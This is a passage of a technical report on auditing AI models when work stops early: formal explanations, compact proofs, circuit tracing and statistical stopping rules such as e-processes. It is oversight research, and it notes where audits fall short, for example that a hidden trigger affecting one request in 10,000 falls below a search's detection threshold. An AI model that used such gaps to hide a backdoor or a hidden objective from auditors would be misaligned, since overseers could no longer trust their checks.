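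Unnecessary features matter if the auditor uses the explanation's size as evidence. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that size helps identify wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. Timeouts also change the size, so the auditor should compare explanations produced under the same time limits.

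### Stopping while counting explanations

A single explanation can omit an important feature, so an auditor may want to list every explanation. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) proposed scoring each feature by the share of minimal sufficient explanations that contain it. In the example, feature 1 scores 2/3 and each of the others scores 1/3.

If the work stops after listing {1,2} and {1,3}, feature 1 scores 1, features 2 and 3 score 1/2, and features 4 and 5 score 0. Both listed explanations are true, but the scores wrongly suggest both that the classifier needs feature 1 and that it ignores features 4 and 5.

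An incomplete list of explanations still supports some weaker conclusions. A feature that appears in at least one listed explanation has a true score above 0, and a feature missing from at least one has a true score below 1. The auditor can therefore say that features 1, 2 and 3 matter, and that features 2 to 5 are not indispensable. If feature 4 recorded an applicant's sex, the auditor could not rule out discrimination based on its provisional score of 0. But if sex appeared in even one listed explanation, the auditor could still conclude that the classifier can use it.

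How misleading the scores are depends on which explanations are found first. If the list had been {1,2} and {4,5}, the errors in the five scores would have added up to 1 instead of 4/3. Yu and colleagues therefore look for varied explanations. Their algorithm searches for contrastive explanations and collects sufficient ones along the way. Suppose it has already found {1,2} and {1,3}. It picks a minimal set that overlaps both, such as {1}, and checks whether changing feature 1 alone could change the answer. Changing feature 1 could not, so {1} is not a contrastive explanation and the other four features are sufficient. The algorithm then deletes the features it doesn't need, which leaves {4,5}, a sufficient explanation that shares no features with the first two.

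The researchers tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They shrank images to 10 by 10 pixels so they could compute the exact scores, and explained 15 images for each task. The table shows the total error across all 100 pixels after different amounts of time.

| Task | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 3 | 5.74 | 4.97 | 3.37 | 2.67 |
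| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 4.16 | 2.94 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Pneumonia or normal X-ray | 5.37 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 1.64 |

An error of 5.74 averages about 0.06 per pixel. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate importance by sampling, had errors between 8 and 18 but took less than a second. The comparison favours the new method because LIME and SHAP were designed to measure importance in other ways.

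Yu and colleagues could not compute exact scores for full-size images, so they compared shorter runs with a two-hour run. Measured against that run, errors fell from between 8 and 12 after ten seconds to between 2 and 3 after an hour. This shows that the scores were stabilizing, but not that they were approaching the correct values. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the scores converge quickly in general.

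Searching for contrastive explanations gives good early estimates but is slow to finish. In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) compared it with searching directly for sufficient explanations, on 75 inputs from image and text datasets. The direct search took 54 minutes on average to reach the exact scores, while the contrastive search took more than five hours. Their combined method starts with the contrastive search and switches to the direct one when the contrastive explanations become much smaller than the sufficient ones, or when their size stabilises. It finished in 58 minutes on average and kept most of the contrastive search's early advantage. On a set of sarcastic and ordinary headlines, however, the direct search was better from the start.

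The switching method makes stopping early less harmful, but the auditor cannot use it to measure how far off the current scores are. The researchers could measure the error only because they let the runs finish.

### Allowing for unanswered checks

Keeping a feature after a timeout is safe, but it mixes features that matter with features the verifier could not settle. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate them. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts features into three groups:

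- **Invariants** can all vary together without changing the output, and the verifier has proved it.
- **Counterfactuals** are features for which the verifier has found a change of output.
- **Unknowns** are features for which it reached no answer in time.

FaVeX also lets the unknown features vary in later checks, which makes changes in the output easier to find. Suppose the verifier times out while testing feature 3 in the five-feature example. Ordinary deletion keeps 3, 4 and 5 without distinguishing between them. FaVeX marks 3 as unknown and lets it vary along with 1 and 2. It then finds that also turning off either feature 4 or feature 5 can change the answer. The auditor can report 4 and 5 as counterfactuals and 3 as unresolved.

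The difference was large on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. With a 60-second limit per check, the standard definition gave explanations averaging 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had found no counterfactuals, so every pixel in those explanations was included because its check timed out. Each explanation took about four hours. Under the new definition, the explanations averaged 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactuals, and took 74 minutes. These averages come from only three images.

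Labeling a feature a counterfactual shows that it can help to change the output, but not that every minimal explanation contains it. In a nine-feature example in the paper, one feature was invariant under the standard definition but became a counterfactual when an unknown feature could also vary.

### Measuring the distance to a minimal explanation

An auditor may also want to know how many unnecessary features remain. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) puts an upper limit on that number. It uses fast, approximate bounds to delete many features at once. It has to consider their combined effect, because features that can be deleted individually can't always be deleted together, like features 1 and 4 in the example. The remaining set is certain to be sufficient, but it may still contain unnecessary features that the approximate bounds failed to identify.

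FAME then checks whether it can change the output by changing a remaining feature along with the deleted ones. If it can, that feature has to stay. Otherwise, the feature is a candidate for deletion. For {3,4,5}, the search would show that 4 and 5 have to stay and leave only 3 as a candidate, so the auditor would know that at most one feature was unnecessary.

The researchers compared this limit with the result of an exact search. All the figures are averages.

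| Network | Features in FAME's explanation | Possibly unnecessary | Removed by exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 225 | 44 | 0.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 122 | 104 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 333 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 322 | 220 | 0 |

The limit was always valid but often very loose. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, it allowed for up to 220 unnecessary features, but an exact search found none. That search raised the average time from 7 to 138 seconds. An auditor with little time could reasonably have skipped it, but could not have known beforehand that it would find nothing.

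Deleting features in a different order might lead to a smaller set, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest one. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest explanation in additive models, which calculate a score by adding up terms that each depend on only some of the features. The verifier puts a lower and an upper bound on how much each term could reduce the score if some of its features varied. From these bounds, the algorithm calculates a set of features that is sufficient even if every loss is as large as its upper bound, and a lower limit on the size of any sufficient explanation. It tightens the bounds until the size of the set equals that limit.

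The five-feature classifier can be written as an additive model. It scores one point for each pair that is on, {1,2}, {1,3} or {4,5}, subtracts half a point, and answers yes if the result is at least zero. With every feature on, the score is 2.5. Suppose the verifier has initially established only that, for each pair, letting one or both features vary could lower the score by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The pessimistic calculation lets only one pair vary, since varying two could lower the score by 3 points. It frees features 4 and 5 and returns {1,2,3} as the features to fix. In the optimistic calculation, varying all three pairs lowers the score by only 1.5 points, so perhaps no feature needs to be fixed.

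If the work stops there, the auditor has a sufficient explanation with three features but no useful lower limit on its size. Now suppose the verifier narrows its bounds on the loss from each pair to 0.9 and 1.1 points. The pessimistic calculation can now leave two pairs unfixed, and it returns {4,5}. In the optimistic calculation, leaving all three pairs unfixed would lose 2.7 points, which is too much, so at least one pair must stay fixed. Both answers now have two features, so the search is finished.

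On the HELOC credit dataset, this method's explanations contained an average of 38% of the features and took 15 minutes. Deletion kept 72% or 78%, depending on the order, and took about an hour. On California housing data, however, deletion was faster and found smaller explanations. The method can produce larger explanations because it uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a feature that appears in several terms may take a different value in each. It finds the smallest set that meets this definition, but a smaller one may be sufficient in the ordinary sense. Refaeli and colleagues show that the two definitions can be made to agree when the features interact only within small, separate groups.

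### Proving something from a partly understood mechanism

All these explanations concern a model's inputs. Auditors also want to explain its internal computation, and a partial explanation of that can support a proof too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits in vision models and prove that each circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. Most methods for finding circuits don't guarantee this.

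*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers examined the weights and found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

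They then wrote proofs that relied on this mechanism to different degrees. Where a proof did not account for part of the computation, they assumed that part behaved in the most harmful way possible. The table gives three of the results.

| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its main paths and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
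| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

All three guarantees are true of the same models. The 70.2% is a lower limit, not an estimate. The models do much better than that because the unexplained parts are mostly harmless, but a proof cannot assume they are. Without one refinement in how it handled those parts, the shortest proof in the table guaranteed only 35%. Some other proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

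This approach is useful in an interrupted audit because the proof is valid even if the researchers have misunderstood the model. A mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. The strength of the guarantee is therefore also a test of the explanation, and researchers later applied this test to networks that learn group operations, where earlier explanations had been incomplete. An auditor who has completed several proofs can report the strongest guarantee, because each proof holds independently.

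Compact proofs are hard to use on larger models mainly because the worst-case assumptions accumulate. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained effects in several components could combine, in the worst case, into an error large enough to make the guarantee worthless. The auditor also needs a precise measure of good performance, which is easy to define for "picks the largest number" but not for "has no hidden objective."

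### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Circuit tracing works on much larger models, but it does not provide guarantees of this kind. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Anthropic, in which researchers train a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. The replacement approximates the layers' outputs using features that people can try to interpret. The researchers then graph how these features influence each other and the model's next word.

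Even with the largest set of features tested for an 18-layer language model, the replacement model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. These terms force the two models to produce identical outputs. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the terms are specific to the prompt, so the match does not extend to other inputs. The match also does not show that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by changing features and checking whether the effects agreed with the graph. They found general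 agreement, with some deviations.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The **completeness score** is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or input words instead of error terms, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output.
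- The **replacement score** is the share of paths from input to output that run entirely through features.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for circuit tracing, reached a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The replacement score is lower partly because one error term anywhere on a path lowers it. If 95% of the influence at each step came from features, only about 81% would avoid error terms over four steps.

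Even a graph with a perfect score would not explain everything. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moves from one word to another but not why. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph shows little influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention, an effect the method does not capture.

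Researchers lose more information when they simplify the graph enough to read it. The standard settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The simplified graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. An auditor who runs out of time while reading it will have followed only some of the paths through an already incomplete graph.

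### Which guarantees are available for which models

The methods with the strongest guarantees have so far worked only on small or specialised models.

| Method | What is certain if the work stops early | Largest or most complex model in the work described here |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, including FaVeX and FAME | The remaining features are sufficient | Image classifier with 17 million parameters |
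| Listing explanations | Each listed explanation is sufficient, but the importance scores may be wrong | Boosted trees, with up to 40 trees per class |
| Pessimistic and optimistic answers | The pessimistic set is sufficient, and the optimistic answer limits how small a qualifying set can be | Additive neural networks for tabular data |
| Compact proofs | Every completed proof gives a valid minimum accuracy | One-layer transformer with about 8,300 parameters |
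| Circuit tracing | The measured effects of changes to features, on the prompts tested | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The first method is less widely applicable than the figure of 17 million parameters suggests. Researchers had trained that classifier to resist small changes to its input, which also makes it easier to verify. The guarantee covers only limited changes to each pixel of one image. Auditors cannot yet get a comparable guarantee about why a large language model gave an answer, let alone about how it will behave in general.

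A circuit found under a deadline can still be useful evidence. In the omelette case, steering established a cause even though most of the computation remained unexplained. The auditor can report a tested effect like that as a finding. The auditor should list the graph's untested connections separately as hypotheses, along with the graph's replacement score and a note that the graph does not explain attention.

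## Statistical stopping rules for audits

A proof about a network holds no matter when the run stops, but most audit evidence comes from samples. An auditor tries some prompts, or steers some features, and generalises from the results. An auditor who decides when to stop by looking at the results can mistake chance variation for a finding. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s.

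### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the new model lies no more often than the old one". The auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This limit holds only if the auditor tests once, at a time chosen without regard to the data.

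Suppose the auditor instead tests at the end of each day and stops at the first p-value below 5%. Each test is another chance for a random run of bad results to push the p-value below 5%. If five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Because each test includes all the earlier data, the true chance is about 14%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the figures for equally spaced tests, using results that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977.

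| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, gives about 19% for five looks, but the table gives that figure for ten. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* agrees with the table.

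A p-value calculated at a deadline is valid if the auditor was always going to test once, at that time, however little data there is by then. It is invalid if the results influenced when the work ended, or could have. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a trial with 50 patients whose sponsor would have paid for 30 more after a promising result. The sponsor decides against it, and the trial ends at 50 as planned. The p-value is still invalid, because a different result from the first 50 patients would have led to a larger trial. An auditor who asks for two more days only when the evidence is borderline has the same problem, even in audits where they don't ask. So does a developer who retests until a checkpoint passes, though in that case the error is a false pass.

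### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester check the results after every case. The tester names two hypotheses and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

Suppose a model has to handle at least 90% of a certain kind of request correctly, and the auditor wants to detect a model that manages only 70%. The auditor tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test results at a 70% success rate divided by their probability at a 90% success rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The auditor raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20, accepts the model if it falls to 1/20, and otherwise tests another case. A model that succeeds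 90% of the time then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, and a model that succeeds 70% of the time has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

Twelve successes in a row are enough for acceptance, since 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.049. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the expected number of cases before an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth per case in the logarithm of the ratio. For a model at 70%, that is 3.0/0.154, or about 20 cases. A model at 90% needs about 25 cases on average for acceptance.

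Acceptance means that the results fit 90% much better than 70%. The model may still be below 90%, because a model at 82% could end up at either boundary. If time runs out while the ratio is between the boundaries, the verdict is inconclusive.

### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials usually analyse their data only a few times before the end, so statisticians can plan for each look. Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look, about 2.2% for three looks. O'Brien and Fleming later proposed thresholds that start very strict and relax towards the end, as *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes.

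*Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, uses the O'Brien–Fleming method. The researchers planned analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with significance thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, which keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Adding the two earlier analyses raised the planned number of patients only from 546 to 560.

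This would suit an audit with scheduled reviews, say on days 5, 10 and 15. An early alarm would require overwhelming evidence, while the final test would be almost as sensitive as an ordinary one. But the guarantee depends on following the schedule. If the auditor unexpectedly loses access on day 12, the day 10 analysis is still valid at its own threshold, but day 12 has no threshold unless the plan included a way to calculate one.

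### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. Its error guarantee holds no matter when or why the auditor stops. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a betting game. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis, reinvesting everything after each case. The odds are set so that no strategy makes money on average if the null hypothesis is true. A large fortune is therefore evidence that it is false.

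The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. If the model's true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier per case is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which equals 1 before rounding, so the auditor breaks even on average. If the model does better than 90%, the auditor loses money on average. The table shows one possible audit.

| Case | Result | Evidence after the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.78 |
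| 2 | Failure | 2.33 |
| 3 | Success | 1.81 |
| 4 | Success | 1.41 |
| 5 | Failure | 4.23 |
| 6 | Success | 3.29 |
| 7 | Failure | 9.88 |
| 8 | Success | 7.69 |
| 9 | Failure | 23.06 |

Four failures in nine cases bring the evidence above 20, so the auditor can raise an alarm. Failures in the first three cases would also have been enough, because each failure triples the evidence and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

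The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that an e-process ever reaches a given level when the null hypothesis is true. For a level of 20, the limit is 1/20. To see why, suppose the auditor starts with $1 in a fair game and plans to stop as soon as the fortune reaches $20. No stopping plan can raise the average final fortune above $1. If more than one audit in twenty reached $20, those audits alone would bring the average above $1.

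The limit applies to the whole run, so an alarm remains valid even if the evidence later declines. A success on the tenth case would lower it to 17.9, but the auditor could still report that it had reached 20. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) proves that limiting the chance of error at every possible stopping time is equivalent to limiting the chance of ever making an error. It also shows that any method with this guarantee either has the structure of a fair game or can be replaced by one that does and is at least as good.

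*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies with two identical groups and 100 looks at the data. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave a false alarm in 37.6% of studies, while the paper's e-value procedure gave one in 2.2%.

Methods that remain valid whenever the auditor stops are less sensitive than ordinary ones. For 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 0.20 on either side of the average. An example from Ramdas and colleagues of an interval that allows stopping at any time extends 0.33. Making it as narrow as the ordinary interval would take about three times as many measurements. An auditor who is certain of the deadline and will test only once should use the ordinary method.

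The auditor also has to choose which alternative success rate to bet on. A poor choice doesn't cause false alarms, but it can keep the auditor from detecting a model that fails the requirement. In the example, the evidence tends to grow only if the success rate is below about 81%. A model that succeeds 85% of the time fails the 90% requirement, yet the evidence against it would usually shrink. The auditor can reduce this problem by dividing the starting dollar among several alternatives, such as 70%, 80% and 85%, and adding up the fortunes. The auditor can also re-estimate the failure rate from past cases before each new bet.

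Weak evidence against a hypothesis does not show that the hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues point out that when evidence is measured by winnings from bets against a hypothesis, someone who starts with a dollar and never bets will finish with a dollar, however false the hypothesis is.

### What a clean sample supports

An auditor who finds no failures still needs to calculate how high the failure rate could be. Suppose an auditor tests 300 cases drawn at random from the requests a model will receive, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n cases without a failure is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

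This bound remains valid when an audit is cut short. If the auditor stops after 200 clean cases, the limit is 1.5%, whether the auditor ran out of time or chose to stop then. The limit is wrong only if a model with a higher failure rate produced no failures in its first 200 cases, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But the bound applies only to a run with no failures. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the auditor dismisses that failure as a fluke and starts a new count, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

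A failure rate below 1% can still hide a serious problem. A million requests could include nearly 10,000 failures, and these may be concentrated in one kind of request. If 5% of requests are of that kind, the model could fail on almost a fifth of them and still have an overall failure rate below 1%. Auditors therefore rarely rely on random cases alone. They also look for weak spots and use earlier results to choose what to test next.

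### Auditors who choose their cases

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor can establish by searching for failure modes. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of use and on which the system's average score is below a required level. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and scores the system's answer. The auditor can use the results so far to decide which group to pick next and when to stop.

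The researchers set up two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it raises an alarm. The auditor's null is that the search will succeed, meaning that from some point within a budget of m cases, every group the auditor picks will be a failing one. Rejecting this null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor tests the model's null hypothesis with an e-process like the one above. If no group is below the required level, every bet is fair or unfavourable whichever group the auditor picks, so picking the most suspicious one does not raise the false alarm rate.

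A pass is harder to interpret. It certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the search eventually settles on groups below the required level. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such a strategy, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a good enough statistical model of where the system fails can meet this condition. But the result concerns an unlimited budget, so an auditor with 250 cases cannot use it to determine how much to trust a pass.

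They also prove that no valid test lets an auditor usefully declare a pass before the budget is spent. Suppose two audits with a budget of 40 have identical first 39 cases, but the search settles on a failing group from case 40 onwards in the first audit and never does in the second. A rule that uses only the first 39 cases cannot distinguish the two audits. If it leads the auditor to wrongly declare a pass in the first audit at most 5% of the time, it can lead to a correct pass in the second at most 5% of the time, which the auditor could match by ignoring the data and declaring a pass at random one time in twenty.

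Even after that, a pass takes time, because the test counts only evidence from case m onwards. Suppose the required success rate is 85% and the auditor bets on 95%. Each success then multiplies the evidence by 1.12 and each failure divides it by 3, so the fastest possible pass takes 27 successes in a row. With a budget of 40, a pass can't come before case 66, while an alarm can come within the first few cases. An auditor who expects an interruption can set a smaller budget beforehand, but this makes the audit less demanding. Reducing the budget after seeing a run of good results would be another form of peeking.

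This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, which can support an all-clear at any time. That bound concerns the overall failure rate, and random cases are direct evidence about that rate. The auditor's null is a prediction about where a search will lead, and it depends on choices the auditor hasn't made yet.

#### The science-question simulation

The researchers tested the method on 448 difficult science questions. No AI model answered them. Instead, the researchers assigned each kind of question a probability of a correct answer, so they knew where the failures were. The required accuracy was 85%. In three of the four conditions, chemistry fell below it, with accuracy ranging from 25–40% in the worst condition to 60–77% in the mildest. The fourth condition had no failure mode. They ran each condition 100 times, with at most 250 cases per audit.

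Adaptive auditors, which used each answer to decide where to look next, detected the failures far more often than auditors with a fixed plan. The best method re-estimated the failure rate as it went and spread its bets over different starting points, since an auditor may need time to find the weak group. An auditor told the location of the failures in advance needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed faulty models. One sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels, and another used 30 earlier cases to learn where to look, then stopped learning. Their passes were statistically correct, because the models had passed those audits, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the models were sound. When a model had no failure mode, every method usually passed it, but the better auditors needed more cases because they kept looking for the hardest questions.

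The simulation was easier than many real audits. Chemistry made up 187 of the 448 questions, or 42%, so the failing group was large and shared a clear subject. A hidden trigger that affects one request in 10,000 would fall far below the researchers' 5% minimum size for a failure mode.

#### The clinical-notes audit

The second experiment used a real system, in which a language model extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers to compare. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but 58% of the time on identifying high-priority patients and 100% on the date of last substance use. An auditor who checked only the average would have passed the system, even though eleven categories were below the required 83%.

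The adaptive auditor wasn't given the category of each answer. It used a numerical representation of the note and the instructions, and learned to sample the less accurate categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The same method as before detected failures more often than any other, except for an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

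Here too, the search had many categories to find, since more than a third were below the required level. In both experiments, automated auditors judged a system only by its answers. Zhou and colleagues leave audits by people, or by people working with AI agents, to future research.

### Does the stopping rule affect the evidence?

Some statisticians think that worrying about stopping rules is a mistake. Suppose two auditors test whether steering a feature changes a model's behaviour more than half the time. One plans to run 12 trials. The other plans to stop after the third trial with no change. Both end up running 12 trials and seeing 9 changes. But the first auditor's p-value is 7.3% and the second's is 3.3%, so only the second would report a significant effect at the 5% level. The p-values differ because the two plans could have led to different results.

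According to the likelihood principle, this difference is unjustified. The data are 4.8 times as probable if steering works 75% of the time as if it works 50% of the time, whatever the auditor intended, and on this view that ratio is all the evidence the data provide about which rate is right. Researchers can therefore stop when they like. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that they may collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) holds that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the researcher reports a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, averaging over a prior distribution if a hypothesis allows a range of values.

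The opposing view is that a measure of evidence should limit how often it misleads people. A method that lets an auditor keep testing until the result looks bad is acceptable to a developer only if the auditor can say how often it would fail a sound model.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, showed that much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for three different properties:

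- **Independence from the stopping rule.** The same data give the same Bayes factor whatever rule ended the study. This holds if the researcher fixed the priors beforehand.
- **Calibration.** If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then among all studies that end with odds of 3 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true three times as often as the other. This holds on average over the prior, so it reassures only someone who believes the prior.
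- **Control of false alarms.** The chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 when the null hypothesis is true is at most 5%. This holds if the null hypothesis is a single value. If it is a range, the limit generally holds only on average over the prior.

The earlier example shows how the last guarantee can fail. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the success rate is somewhere between 90% and 100%, with every value equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of failure on the first case is 5%. A failure therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.3/0.05, or 6, and a success by 0.7/0.95, or 0.74. If the true rate is 90%, the null hypothesis is true, but the average multiplier is about 1.26, so the bet against the null is profitable.

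Hendriksen and colleagues proved that certain standard tests are exceptions and keep full control of false alarms under a mild restriction on the stopping rule. These include a Bayesian version of the t-test with a particular prior. But some widely used default priors depend on the planned sample size, and with those even the first property fails. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) concludes that only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs about every parameter of interest can fully handle optional stopping.

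Chugg and colleagues compared the main measures of evidence on 21 criteria drawn from the rival schools, and none met all of them. But when both hypotheses are single values, the likelihood ratio is also an e-process, so both sides can accept the same number. In the steering example, both auditors could report 4.8, well below 20.

Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that the need for error control depends on the stakes. Exploratory work needs only basic consistency, while a final decision about money or health calls for firm guarantees. In an audit, a Bayes factor with a rough prior is good enough to decide which feature to examine next. A verdict that a developer or regulator will act on needs error control, because they may not share the auditor's prior.

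Polson and colleagues give the threshold that minimises expected loss as the prior odds that the model is sound, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss. If the auditor thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault and the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 99. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 9.9. Ville's inequality gives a false-alarm limit for either threshold, so error control alone does not determine which one to use.

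### Findings that are too large when work stops early

A valid alarm can still come with a misleading estimate. Clinical trials that stop early because a treatment looks beneficial tend to stop when the measured effect is at a "random high", as *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* puts it. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* reviewed 143 such trials. The median trial stopped after only 66 patients had experienced the event that led to the decision, and the median reduction in the risk of that event was almost half. Most of the reports left out information readers need to judge the decision, and 129 gave no analysis adjusted for stopping early.

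*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared trials that stopped early with others on the same question. The trials that stopped early found larger effects, especially when they had recorded fewer than 500 events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the other trials showed no significant benefit. Having a formal stopping rule made no difference to the gap. A stopping rule limits how often a trial declares a benefit that doesn't exist, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect. The protocol for a follow-up study, *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, puts the average overestimate at about 30%.

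Berry, Carlin and Connor replied in a letter that stopping early does not substantively bias estimates of treatment effects. The best argument for their view is that the comparison group, trials that ran to completion, is also selected, because a trial that could have stopped early but didn't had interim results that were not especially good. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, studied the effect of leaving out the trials that stopped. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, they found a bias of about 10–20% in adequately powered trials that had one interim analysis halfway through and continued past it. Pooling all the trials, including those that stopped, gave an "essentially unbiased" estimate.

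Comparing stopped trials with completed ones exaggerates how much early stopping inflates estimated effects, and the average across all trials may be accurate. But someone who has only a single trial that stopped at a high estimate should expect the true effect to be smaller. An auditor who has just raised an early alarm is usually in that position.

The e-process example has the same property. Even if the true failure rate is 20%, the observed rate is at least 30% for any alarm within the first 20 cases, and 100% for an alarm after three cases. The auditor can report the alarm but should estimate the failure rate from new cases. If there is no time for that, the report should say that the observed rate is probably too high.

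### Applying the rules to a model's internals

These methods assume that the auditor knows how probable each result would be if the null hypothesis were true. This is often difficult to know in an interpretability audit, because the auditor chooses which features to inspect, the features depend on one another, and they are not drawn from an established population.

The auditor's choice of what to examine is the easiest problem to handle. An e-process remains valid if the null hypothesis covers every choice the auditor could make, as the model's null does for large groups of inputs. The null doesn't cover a single feature selected because it looked alarming. The auditor can instead choose a group, such as every feature whose label mentions deception, and draw features from it at random. If the auditor examines 20 separate hypotheses and reports the most striking, the threshold also has to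 rise. Patra and Jha calculate that 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Raising the e-process threshold from 20 to 400 would bring the overall chance back to at most 5%.

Dependence between cases is a more serious problem. Suppose two features are near-duplicates that always pass or fail together, and the auditor counts them as two cases. A failure then multiplies the evidence by 9 instead of 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.6. At a true success rate of 90%, the average multiplier is 1.44, and false alarms become much more likely. An auditor who does not know how results depend on each other can safely average separate measures of evidence but not multiply them. Dependence also weakens all-clears. If 300 clean prompts are really 30 templates with ten interchangeable variants each, the limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, not 1%.

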